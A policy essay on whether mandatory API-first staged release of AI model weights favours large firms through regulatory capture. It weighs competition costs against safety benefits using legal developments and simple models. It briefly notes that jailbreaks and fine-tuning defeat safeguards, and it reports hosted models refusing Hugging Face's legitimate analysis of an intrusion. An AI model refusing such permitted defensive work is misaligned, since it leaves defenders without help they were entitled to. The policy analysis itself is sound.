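# Incumbent advantage and regulatory capture in mandatory staged AI release

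## What a compulsory API-first stage is, and what capture means

Mandatory staged release is a proposed kind of AI regulation. In one version, the developer of a capable model may at first offer it only as an online service it controls, and may publish the model for download only later. Supporters want the delay because nobody can take back a published model. Critics say such a law would benefit large firms, which already own servers and employ lobbyists, and would burden the companies, universities and volunteers who publish models or build on published ones. Neither the United States nor the European Union has enacted such a law, so both sides argue mostly from related cases.

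### Weights, APIs and publication

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and powerful enough hardware can run and modify the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let users send requests and receive answers through an API (application programming interface), or it can post the weights for anyone to download. A model whose weights are posted this way is open-weight, whether or not the developer also releases its code and training data. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device, and that most of the capable ones, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, are Chinese.

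*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted behind a simple interface, available by API, downloadable, and fully open. More open release makes outside research easier and control harder. An API provider can watch for risky behaviour, limit how fast a user sends requests and cut off a customer. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this, and users can remove content filters.

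The provider can also switch off a hosted model, which it can't do once the weights are published. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic disabled both worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can get past a released model's safeguards by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or jailbreaking (writing prompts that defeat the safeguards). Jailbreaks also work on hosted models, but the provider can notice them and fix the weakness for every user.

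A 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, said restrictions work best before a capability appears in an open-weight model, because it may be impossible to remove from circulation afterwards. NTIA calls the interval between a capability's arrival in the leading closed models and its arrival in open ones the "policymaking runway". Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that this interval is four to seven months for cyber capabilities. Because open release is so hard to reverse, holding back the first open model with a given dangerous skill gains much more than holding back the fifth.

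### GPT-2, and what compulsion changes

The best-known staged release was voluntary. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, in February 2019, it worried that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released four sizes one at a time: 124 million parameters (roughly, weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that larger versions wrote more coherent text, so the company could study the smaller ones before deciding whether to release the next. Meanwhile, four research partners, at Cornell, Middlebury, Oregon and Texas, studied misuse, detection and bias. They worked under a non-commercial agreement, through a secure interface to the larger models, or both.

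OpenAI found some talk of misuse on public forums but little sign that anyone was acting on it, though it admitted that it could not see what governments and skilled criminals were doing. It also found that it did not control the timetable, because a student at the Technical University of Munich and a group of students at Brown University independently replicated the model. The Munich student decided not to publish, but the Brown group did, partly to show that it could be done.

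GPT-2 was released in stages by size, but each version went straight to public download, so the release was not API-first. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI launched in 2022, came closer to an API-first release. The company offered a hosted version first and meant to publish the weights afterwards, but Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days. More recently, Meta put its Muse Spark 1.1 model on an API in July 2026 and by August was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2, according to Tech Policy Press.

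In all of these cases the developer decided when to start, who got access and when to stop, and it bore the commercial cost of waiting. Rivals were free to publish first. A statute would bind them too, which would fix the weakness that the Brown replication exposed, but it would also create a competition problem, because a rival may not have the servers to run an API.

Under an API-first law, someone other than the developer would have to decide which models the rule covers, how long the wait lasts, what ends it, and whether a developer is at fault if weights leak early. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models (2021)*, a Stanford report, proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it after publishing unflattering results. An API-first law would also take control of the timing away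 from the developer, and each of these decisions would be worth lobbying over.

### Four different rules

Public debate tends to run four policies together.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Can the public ever download the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory API-first stage | Offer the model only through an API for a period | Yes, once the stage ends |
| Pre-release testing | Let evaluators look for dangerous capabilities before release | Yes, unless the rule adds a power to block |
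| Licensing | Get a government's permission before training or release | Only if the licence allows it |
| Ban on open weights | Keep the weights of covered models private | No |

A law could require both testing and an API-first stage, which yield different information. Evaluators can test a model before the public has used it, and a developer whose model passes could then publish the weights immediately. An API-first stage lets the public, including criminals, use the model under observation, which may reveal uses that no evaluator thought of.

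The other boundaries depend mostly on how the stage ends. If it ends on a fixed date, the rule is a delay. If it ends only when an agency is satisfied, the rule amounts to licensing, because the developer needs permission to publish the weights. If the agency is never satisfied, the rule is a ban. One option NTIA listed in 2024 was to bar the open sharing of weights while letting the public use hosted models, with no mention of an end date. NTIA warned that such restrictions would substantially burden the open-weight ecosystem and should require significant evidence of risk, which it did not think existed at the time.

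A rule can also work as a ban on open weights without mentioning them. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, give the example of California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have given developers monitoring and other duties after a model's release, which they cannot perform on copies they no longer hold. A proposal that is "only" a licensing scheme may therefore still prevent the release of open models.

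### The law in December 2026

No statute in force in the United States or the European Union requires an API-first stage. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It relaxes some duties for open-source models, but the European Commission states that this doesn't apply to the duties on models with "systemic risk", the most capable class. Providers of those models must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure safety and security. One way they can show compliance is by following a Code of Practice, which the Commission describes as voluntary. The Code's safety chapter lists staged access as an example of a suitable precaution, including by not offering the weights for download at first. A company that signs the Code might well conclude that it needs such a stage, but it might also choose other precautions if they suit the way it plans to distribute the model.

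American state law lets developers choose their release channel. California's SB 53 covers matters such as whistleblower protection and incident reports, which are due within 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model.

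The operative federal text is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets up a voluntary framework under which the government may examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to trusted partners, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, although the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's conduct since then amounts to such licensing. The administration has not published the framework, so some uncertainty remains. But the order does not authorise a compulsory API-first stage, and the June action against Anthropic restricted hosted access, which an API-first law would leave open.

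This could change quickly. In early December, Congress was considering three bills: the SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had separately drafted a duty of care for AI firms, a blocking power and an override of state AI laws. On these accounts, the proposals combine testing with licensing or a veto. Still, an agency that can block a release could perhaps allow a model's API but refuse to let its weights be downloaded, which might create an API-first stage without any legislator having voted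 for one. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that both the American and Chinese governments had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models.

### Who would feel it

Closed developers, such as Anthropic and, for most of its models, OpenAI, already sell access through APIs and keep their weights private, so an API-first stage matches what they already do. Large open-weight developers, such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, can more easily pay for servers than a volunteer group can, but they would lose the ability to release a new model's weights to everyone on the day they finish it.

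Small and non-profit developers face a different change. Solaiman's examples include EleutherAI, a decentralised collective, and BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers that openly built the language model BLOOM. Posting a model file is cheap for such groups, but running a service means paying for hardware by the hour, keeping the service up, and monitoring what strangers do with it.

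Inference hosts are companies that rent out servers to run models, including models made by others. They can normally offer an open-weight model as soon as it is released. During an API-first stage, they could offer it only on the developer's behalf, and only if the law counted a rented server as a service the developer controls. Whether the law does so matters as much to small developers as to the hosts.

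The last group is the startups and institutions that build on other people's models. A Just Security article argues that most governments, universities and startups will never have the resources to train a frontier model, and that many cannot afford to rely entirely on proprietary ones. Under an API-first rule, they could use the new model through its API on the provider's terms, wait for the weights, or turn to a foreign model that the law does not cover.

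### Capture, and advantage without it

The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement of regulatory capture in 1971, writing that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". He argued that a state can favour an industry by paying subsidies, keeping out new entrants, fixing prices, or holding back substitutes for its product. A few firms gain a lot from such favours and will spend money to get them, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against them. An API-first rule holds back free weights, which are a substitute for paid API access, so it is the kind of favour Stigler had in mind, whatever lawmakers intend.

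*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) applies the theory to AI and adds that agencies lack specialists. They therefore ask the companies for advice, and the companies recommend rules that resemble their own internal practice. Dickinson thinks legislatures should mostly leave new technology to general law, and this view shapes his reading of the history, but even he does not call all regulation futile or malign.

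He also quotes two definitions from a 2006 review by Ernesto Dal Bó. Broadly, capture is the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". Narrowly, it is the process by which regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies meant to control them. The broad definition is too wide for this dispute, because it would cover a company that persuaded a legislator to correct a drafting error. The narrow one leaves out statutes, and markets with several competing firms. A workable definition between the two is an industry using its influence to bend a rule or a regulator towards its own interest and away from the public's.

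*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Steven Salop and David Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. When a measure raises costs for a dominant firm and its many small competitors, the small firms sell less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It gains whenever the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost does. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs each developer a fixed $2 million a year. A firm that answers a billion requests pays a fifth of a cent on each, and a firm that answers ten million pays 20 cents. If the small firms give up and the going price rises by one cent, the large firm collects an extra $10 million and is $8 million better off after paying to comply.

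In the same year, Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described the politics in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists argued publicly for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws, and quietly profited from them, because they shut the legal competition for a day. In the AI case, a researcher who fears an irreversible release could back the same bill as a company that wants more revenue from selling API access. Some companies may hold both motives. The company's profit motive does not settle whether the bill is a good one, just as the bootleggers' support did not show that the Baptists were wrong about drink.

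Incumbent advantage, meaning any gain a rule gives established firms over rivals and entrants, can exist without capture. Suppose a legislature hears from no company and requires 60 days of hosted access because its scientific advisers recommend it. A firm with its own data centres is barely affected, while a university group has to find a host. The rule favours incumbents even though none of them influenced it, a possibility that the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has worked out for drug approval. If incumbents then successfully lobbied to extend the stage to 200 days, purely to hurt their rivals, that would be capture, though the longer stage might still catch a misuse that the shorter one would have missed. Market data can reveal an advantage, but showing capture takes evidence about who influenced the text and what the public lost by it. Neither kind of evidence measures how much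 harm the rule prevents.

California's consumer privacy law of 2018 shows how hard it can be to separate the three. According to Dickinson, legislators rushed it through to head off a stricter ballot initiative, and relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders that softened its requirements. Consumers still gained a right to know how companies share their data. The state attorney general's office expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs, which would probably have been true even if lobbyists had played no part in the law.

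## The case that a compulsory API-first stage entrenches large firms

Most accusations of regulatory capture in AI target Anthropic, and the best-known accuser is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as the Trump administration's AI czar. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). In March 2026, by then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, he said he thought the company wanted a "permissioning regime" in which firms would need federal approval to release a model or to sell AI chips anywhere in the world. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, reports that he also said the motive might be ideological.

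David Sacks repeated the charge in August, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* He wrote that a new agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. He argued that companies would have to wait for approval of their models while China's developers carried on. Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) that Sacks would rather use product liability to discipline the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the accusation.

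Sacks was attacking licensing, and the other critics also wrote about neighbouring rules. The closest to an API-first stage is AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay that opposes licensing, broad liability and any enforced gap between closed and open releases. To apply their objections to a compulsory stage, it helps to separate five claims:

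1. The stage demands servers, account checks and monitoring, which closed developers already have.
2. Its costs are largely fixed, so they weigh most on small developers.
3. Waiting destroys much of an open model's value while rivals keep selling.
4. The stage makes the closed developer's business model the legal default.
5. Large firms will help write the tests for leaving the stage.

### Servers, account checks and monitoring

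A closed developer already runs the API service that the stage requires, while a developer that has only posted files for download would have to set up such a service before it could give its work away. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) makes a similar point about certification: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complex approval process needs, and startups and open-source developers would find the process much harder.

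A small developer without its own servers could rent hosting during an API-first stage, but it couldn't count on the prices that hosts charge for open-weight models already in circulation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and that competition among hosts, from Amazon to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Those hosts compete because they can all download the same weights. During an API-first stage the weights are still private, so the developer would have to pick a host, trust it with the weights and negotiate a price. It might still get a good deal, since hosts want new models.

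Whether this claim holds therefore depends on whether the law accepts a rented service and whether hosts will take on the account checks and monitoring at a price a university group can pay.

### Costs that do not shrink with the firm

The computing bill for a hosted model grows with the number of users, so it is small for a small service. The fixed costs are legal advice on whether the law covers the model, a monitoring system, a procedure for reporting incidents and someone to answer the regulator.

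Legislators usually respond by exempting small developers. The AI Frontiers essay argues that exemptions for cheap or low-compute models only move the problem, by creating a "regulatory cliff" near the frontier. An open developer has no duties below the coverage threshold, but just above it faces uncertain liability for what strangers do with its model and has no clear way to comply. On this view, an exemption protects a small developer only until its models become good enough to threaten the leading firms. A developer that expects to cross the threshold may decide to stay below it or keep its best model closed.

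Amodei answered this objection in an August 2026 post on X. He wrote that the laws in question exempt whole companies, not just weak models. California's SB 53, for example, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that the testing Anthropic has advocated is stricter for frontier models than for those behind them, which would slow the leaders and help their challengers. Kahn argues by analogy that restaurant chains cope with food-safety rules more easily than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

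The restaurant comparison shows that fixed costs do not necessarily drive most firms out of a market. It is less reassuring about frontier AI, where few organisations can afford to train a model and the loss of even one or two would matter. Amodei's answer is stronger, but it suits a disclosure law better than an API-first stage. Nobody can recall dangerous weights once they are published, whether by a small company or by Google. Exempting developers by revenue would let small companies publish such weights without going through the stage, while a threshold based on capability would still cover a small developer with a very capable model.

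To test the claim, one would compare the yearly cost of compliance with the budget of the smallest developer the law would cover.

### What waiting costs

A model is worth most when it is new, and a closed developer earns money from it on the first day. An open developer can also charge for its API during the stage, but until the weights are released, hosts can't compete to run the model, companies can't install it on their own machines, and outside developers can't freely adapt it. The AI Frontiers essay counts more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 38,000 of Mistral's.

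Some evidence suggests that open and closed models compete closely enough for timing to matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the use of open and closed models in one marketplace shifts with their relative price and capability. An open model held back until a better closed one arrives would presumably lose some of its users permanently. If only open developers had to wait three months, the delay would add to the lag on cyber skills that Hedlin cites and leave them seven to ten months behind.

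Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, worries that American restrictions would leave the open ecosystem dependent on foreign tools. Developers who build on Kimi or Qwen may turn those models into common infrastructure, as an earlier generation did with Linux. A compulsory API-first stage would have the same effect if it bound American developers but left Chinese weights available for download.

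Some critics doubt that the wait would be short. *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, July 2026) predicted that the US government would ban or indefinitely delay any open model clearly more capable than GPT-5.5, and that reviews would be slower for open models than for closed ones.

Delayed release could also hold back defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. Large and determined attackers can steal weights, imitate a hosted model by training on its answers, or use a foreign model, but a hospital's IT department mostly can't. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this by assuming that each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant average rate λ. If the developer keeps restricting access, the chance that a group still has no substitute after time t is e^(−λt), which is also how much an immediate release would have raised the group's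 chance of having the capability by then.

Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so attackers take about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. These rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. After a year of restriction, 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute, compared with 39% of attackers. After a 60-day stage, 89% of defenders and 86% of attackers would still lack one. A short stage therefore holds both groups back almost equally, and the critics' point matters only when the delay is long. Commey also warns that casual misuse, which easy access encourages, could make restriction the better policy even when attackers find substitutes faster.

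Defenders of a stage can reply that some open developers already delay releasing their weights. Commey records that Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service and released the weights 11 days later. Such a delay can even help the developer, because no other host can undercut its price until the weights are out. But a six-month stage set by an agency would be much longer, and the developer would not have chosen it. How much this claim matters depends on what share of a model's lifetime use would fall within the stage, and on whether closed rivals would also have to wait.

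### Custody as the legal default

The fourth claim is the most fundamental, because extra money or a shorter wait wouldn't resolve it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early version of it in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and perhaps licences, for the most capable models.

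He starts from the fact that such models are general-purpose. Nobody can guarantee that a model able to attempt almost any task will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A developer required to guarantee safety must therefore keep the full model to itself and offer the public only a narrow service. An open model could never offer the same guarantee as an approved closed one, even with identical training and data, because anyone could retrain it.

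Howard thought the consequences would go well beyond the market for AI services. People inside the company would still have the unrestricted model and could use it to build better ones, while everyone else had only the service. He expected the gap to grow and feared it would end in violent struggles for control. He also called licensing a strong path to regulatory capture, because a board would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world.

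An API-first stage is milder than what Howard opposed, because the public eventually gets the weights. But if new models keep arriving and each must go through the stage, the public's newest weights will always be at least as old as the stage is long. How much this entrenches large firms depends on how quickly each generation of models helps to build the next.

The AI Frontiers essay argues that closed developers can more easily comply with export controls, licences and liability rules because they keep custody of their models. Open developers give up custody, and regulators judge them by standards of care based mostly on what closed companies do. The essay warns that if frontier models become essential, workers and small businesses will have to rent their tools from a handful of firms, an outcome it calls "digital feudalism".

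In an API-first stage, the custody problem arises when a developer tries to leave the stage. An open developer might host its model for 60 days, watch for abuse, ban the offenders and fix every jailbreak it finds. Its record would be excellent, but it would cover only a model under controls that will disappear when the developer publishes the weights. If the regulator asks for proof of continuing control, the developer can't supply it, however careful it has been. A closed developer doesn't face this problem, because it has no plan to leave the stage.

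In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) proposes reversing the default with a law requiring any model that a company offers to the public to be open-weight from the day of its release. Internal and research models would be exempt. Anthropic's business would then be the one that needs special permission. Few safety advocates would accept such a law, but the proposal shows that a release rule favours one way of doing business over another.

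One possible reply is that control does not have to rest with the developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes how, after release, identity checks and usage monitoring move to the platforms that distribute a model and the companies that deploy it. These controls cover many users, but not someone who runs a copy of the model on private hardware.

The better reply is that the exit test need not mention control. It could measure how dangerous the model is after a skilled team has removed its safeguards, a test that an open developer can take as well as a closed one. The AI Frontiers essay says that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluation and a documented release decision. Amodei likewise calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good" in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), and says that Anthropic has never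 advocated a ban. Whether this claim holds therefore depends on how the bill words the exit condition. A capable model might still fail a fair test, but it would fail because it is dangerous, not because of its developer's business model.

### Who writes the exit test

The Washington Examiner's September 2026 opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares regulatory capture to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics. They could make approval so expensive that no generic reached pharmacies. The AI equivalent would be closed developers choosing the tests a model must pass before its weights may be published.

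Large AI firms have offered to help develop testing and standards. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's head, Hassabis, proposed a testing body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The leading labs would fund it, and companies would provide most of the computing infrastructure and technical talent, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn general standards into practical assessment criteria, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

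FINRA's record gives some grounds for concern. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, although SLCG found at least 13 that deserved it. This is evidence of leniency towards the firms that pay the regulator, but not of severity towards everyone else, which is what critics of an API-first stage fear. An AI body could show both.

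Kahn reports that Sacks himself thought the Hassabis plan had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. That position is awkward because a body that the large labs pay for and staff gives them a more direct route to influence than a public agency would.

Lambert thinks open developers would be outmatched in any such process, because closed companies lobby more effectively and open models have no central economic champion. But he also relays a report that a representative of Reflection AI, an American open-model company, asked for capability-based exemptions for open models at a June meeting on the federal testing framework.

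Institutional design answers the fifth claim in part. Hassabis wants independent experts to hold most of the board's seats, with places for industry, government and the open-source community, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). An independent board is a real safeguard, but it might still depend on lab engineers to tell it what can be measured. Once such a body exists, comparing how long open and closed models with similar test results wait for a decision would be a good test of its independence.

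### The argument without dishonest lobbyists

Only the fifth claim depends on regulatory capture. The first three depend only on differences in cost, and the fourth depends on a badly chosen exit condition. An honest official could write such a condition by accident, because regulators can most easily inspect the safety controls of hosted models.

Even the fifth would partly survive if every lobbyist were honest. Nobody would then slant a test to hurt a rival, but engineers at closed labs have spent years learning to measure how often a hosted model refuses harmful requests and how quickly a provider catches abuse. They could sincerely recommend those measures, and an open-weight model will do poorly on them once users have modified it.

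Sacks's accusation therefore goes further than the argument requires. Someone could believe that Amodei is sincere about the danger of AI and still conclude that a compulsory API-first stage would help Anthropic. Reforms aimed at lobbying, such as disclosure rules and independent boards, would leave that advantage in place because they would not lower server costs or shorten the delay.

### What the critics stand to gain

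The critics have commercial interests too. In July 2026, more than 200 organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against premature restrictions on open models. The signatories included Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which sell chips to anyone who runs a model. Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten and CoreWeave also signed. They rent out computing power and would lose business if new weights arrived late.

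Investors also have a stake. Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Y Combinator signed the letter, and startups in their portfolios can build on free weights instead of paying a closed developer for every request. Sacks's venture firm was an early investor in Uber, SpaceX and Palantir, according to PYMNTS, and all three signed, though he may no longer hold shares in them. The investor Gavin Baker runs Atreides Management, another signatory. On Sacks's podcast, he accused Amodei of wanting Anthropic and the government alone to decide who gets powerful AI.

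Open release can also benefit large technology companies. Lambert notes that Microsoft and Meta have business reasons to release open models, because they make money from products that become more valuable when models are cheap. Nobel and colleagues warn that technology giants can use openness to entrench their own power. Amodei argues that open weights move power towards whoever owns the most chips, mostly the frontier labs and perhaps the hardware makers.

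Startups that build on open models have the most to lose. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley startups, said a ban on open-weights models would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". The association is defending its members' interests, but losing those companies is also the harm to competition that critics describe. Its warning was about a ban, however, and a company that would fail without open weights might well survive a 60-day wait for them.

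Non-profit groups such as EleutherAI and Mozilla, which have less money at stake, also signed the letter. OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models, added their names a few days after its release, once their absence had become news, according to Masnick. A signature therefore does not reliably indicate how a company would lobby on an API-first bill.

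## The case that an API-first stage is worth its effect on competition

Defenders of an API-first stage argue that a developer should learn what it can before releasing a model's weights, even if this does some harm to competition, because the release can't be undone. The July industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which their opponents signed, accepts that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but concludes that people defending against AI-assisted attacks therefore need comparable models of their own.

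### What a host can do that a publisher can't

Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured access* that hosting a model can keep dangerous capabilities out of wide circulation while leaving safe ones available, provided that users can't get around the developer's restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. An API-first stage would apply this arrangement temporarily.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains why an API stage matters most before the weights are published. A developer that finds a flaw after publication can post a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the flaw have an incentive to keep the old one. The paper adds that users sometimes discover new capabilities many months after release, through cleverer prompts or by connecting the model to other software. Even careful testing before launch could miss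 these capabilities.

They also suggest that if a developer has to add many safety measures while it hosts the model, publishing the weights will probably lead to misuse, because people who download them can get round those measures. This partly answers the critics' worry that open developers can never prove continuing control, because a regulator could ask how much control the model needed rather than how much the developer will keep. But this approach also gives a developer that wants to publish a reason not to look for problems.

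Seger and colleagues argue that staged release should be mandatory because a careful developer that waits can lose market share to competitors that don't have to.

Hosting does not fully secure a model, however. According to Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, outsiders gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model during its most restricted trial. Just Security notes that a broader release would also have let others distil Mythos's capabilities by training their own models on its answers. A defender can reply that an API-first stage only needs to be safer than publication.

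A more serious problem is that criminals who know the weights will be released in 60 days can wait for them. The most dangerous users have the most reason to avoid a monitored service, so an API stage with little observed misuse is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the trade-off easier to see. Developers want to publish the weights of 1,000 capable models. Publication brings $2 billion of benefits per model, but for 20 of the models it also leads to severe harm costing $42 billion each. An API-first stage reveals the danger in a quarter of those 20 cases, in time to stop publication. The stage costs $100 million per model in delayed benefits and weaker competition.

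If every developer publishes immediately, the benefits are $2,000 billion and the harm is $840 billion, for a net benefit of $1,160 billion. With the stage, regulators catch five of the 20 dangerous models. That avoids $210 billion of harm and gives up $10 billion of benefits, because the public never gets those five models. The stage itself costs $100 billion, so the net gain from adding it is $100 billion, or $100 million per model.

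In general, let p be the probability of severe harm, d the chance of detecting the danger during the stage, H the cost of the harm, V the benefit of publication and C the cost of the stage. The stage is worthwhile when

p × d × (H − V) > C

Changing one value at a time gives the points at which it stops being worthwhile:

| Quantity | Value in the example | The stage no longer pays if it is |
|---|---|---|
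| Probability of severe harm (p) | 2% | below 1% |
| Chance of detection (d) | 25% | below 12.5% |
| Cost of the harm (H) | $42 billion | below $22 billion |
| Cost of the stage (C) | $100 million | above $200 million |

A small chance of disaster can therefore justify a certain but modest loss, which is the core of the defenders' case. But the result depends heavily on H, which nobody knows, and someone who assumes a trillion-dollar catastrophe can justify almost any delay. The chance of detection is easier to study, because a regulator could hire testers to misuse hosted models and count how many the providers catch, though this would not count the criminals who stay away.

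The example also omits several factors that favour the critics. If half of the avoided harm would have happened anyway because another developer published a similar model, the five catches would prevent $105 billion of harm and forgo $10 billion of benefits. The net benefit of $95 billion would be slightly less than the cost of the stage.

Wrongly keeping a safe model from publication costs $2 billion, so 50 such false alarms, or about one in 20 of the safe models, would wipe out the original gain. Regulatory capture could therefore make the stage worse than no stage at all, even if the agency leaned only slightly towards closed developers. The gain would also disappear if the developers of about 80 of the 1,000 models gave up because of the stage, assuming those models were typical of the rest.

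However, the example counts only the benefit of stopping dangerous models. Waiting might also give hospitals and power companies time to prepare for the 15 that regulators fail to stop. If preparation reduced the harm from those models by a tenth, the stage's benefit would grow by another $63 billion.

### Time to prepare

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) makes the best-known case for using time this way. She observes that the first model to reach a given level of ability is very expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Governments can't keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from criminals forever without ever more intrusive controls. But they get an "adaptation buffer", the period between knowing that a capability is coming and its wide availability. Toner would use it to help infrastructure operators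 improve their security, to screen orders for synthetic DNA and to stockpile protective equipment.

She favours limited efforts to lengthen the buffer, and writes that delaying open releases of new capabilities by a year or two is not far from her own view. She rejects indefinite restriction and does not propose a compulsory API-first stage. She admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or if security is very hard to overhaul. According to Just Security, open models trail closed ones on cyber skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in 2025. A 60-day stage would restore some of the lost time.

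Commey calculates how likely a head start is to help. In his model, selected defenders get a model early, and they benefit if they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the head start lasts t years, the probability of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)t))

Commey's baseline values are 2.5 a year for μ and 0.95 for λ, so defenders take about five months on average. A 60-day head start then succeeds 31% of the time, and a six-month one 60%. Even an unlimited head start succeeds only 72% of the time, because some attackers find a substitute first. With slow defenders (μ of 0.5) and fast attackers (λ of 4), a full year succeeds only 11% of the time. All of these figures would probably be lower for a public API, since attackers could use it too, though under observation.

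Commey also compares whole policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing immediately with safeguards comes out best in 44% of them, a head start followed by publication in 31%, permanent hosting in 18% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. With his baseline values, the head start wins narrowly, and its best length is about 21 months. Commey warns against reading that as a recommendation, but it suggests that an API-first stage may do little for security if it is kept short enough to avoid harming competition.

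Which defenders get the time also matters. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that early access under Glasswing, the programme for trying Mythos on defensive work, went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. A public API would reach far more people, but its safeguards can block defensive work. Commey describes how Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open models, investigated an intrusion in July 2026. Its team first tried hosted commercial models, which refused to analyse the attacker's commands because they looked like part of an attack. The team then finished the job with an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own servers. An API-first law would leave older weights like these available, but defenders who needed the newest model would depend on its provider unless the law required emergency access for verified responders.

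### Who actually proposes a compulsory stage

Support for releasing a model through an API before releasing its weights is easier to find than support for a law requiring that sequence. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), one interviewee suggests releasing research papers first, then an API, and finally the weights once people understand the model's safety better. The interviewee was describing an option for developers, not a legal duty. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

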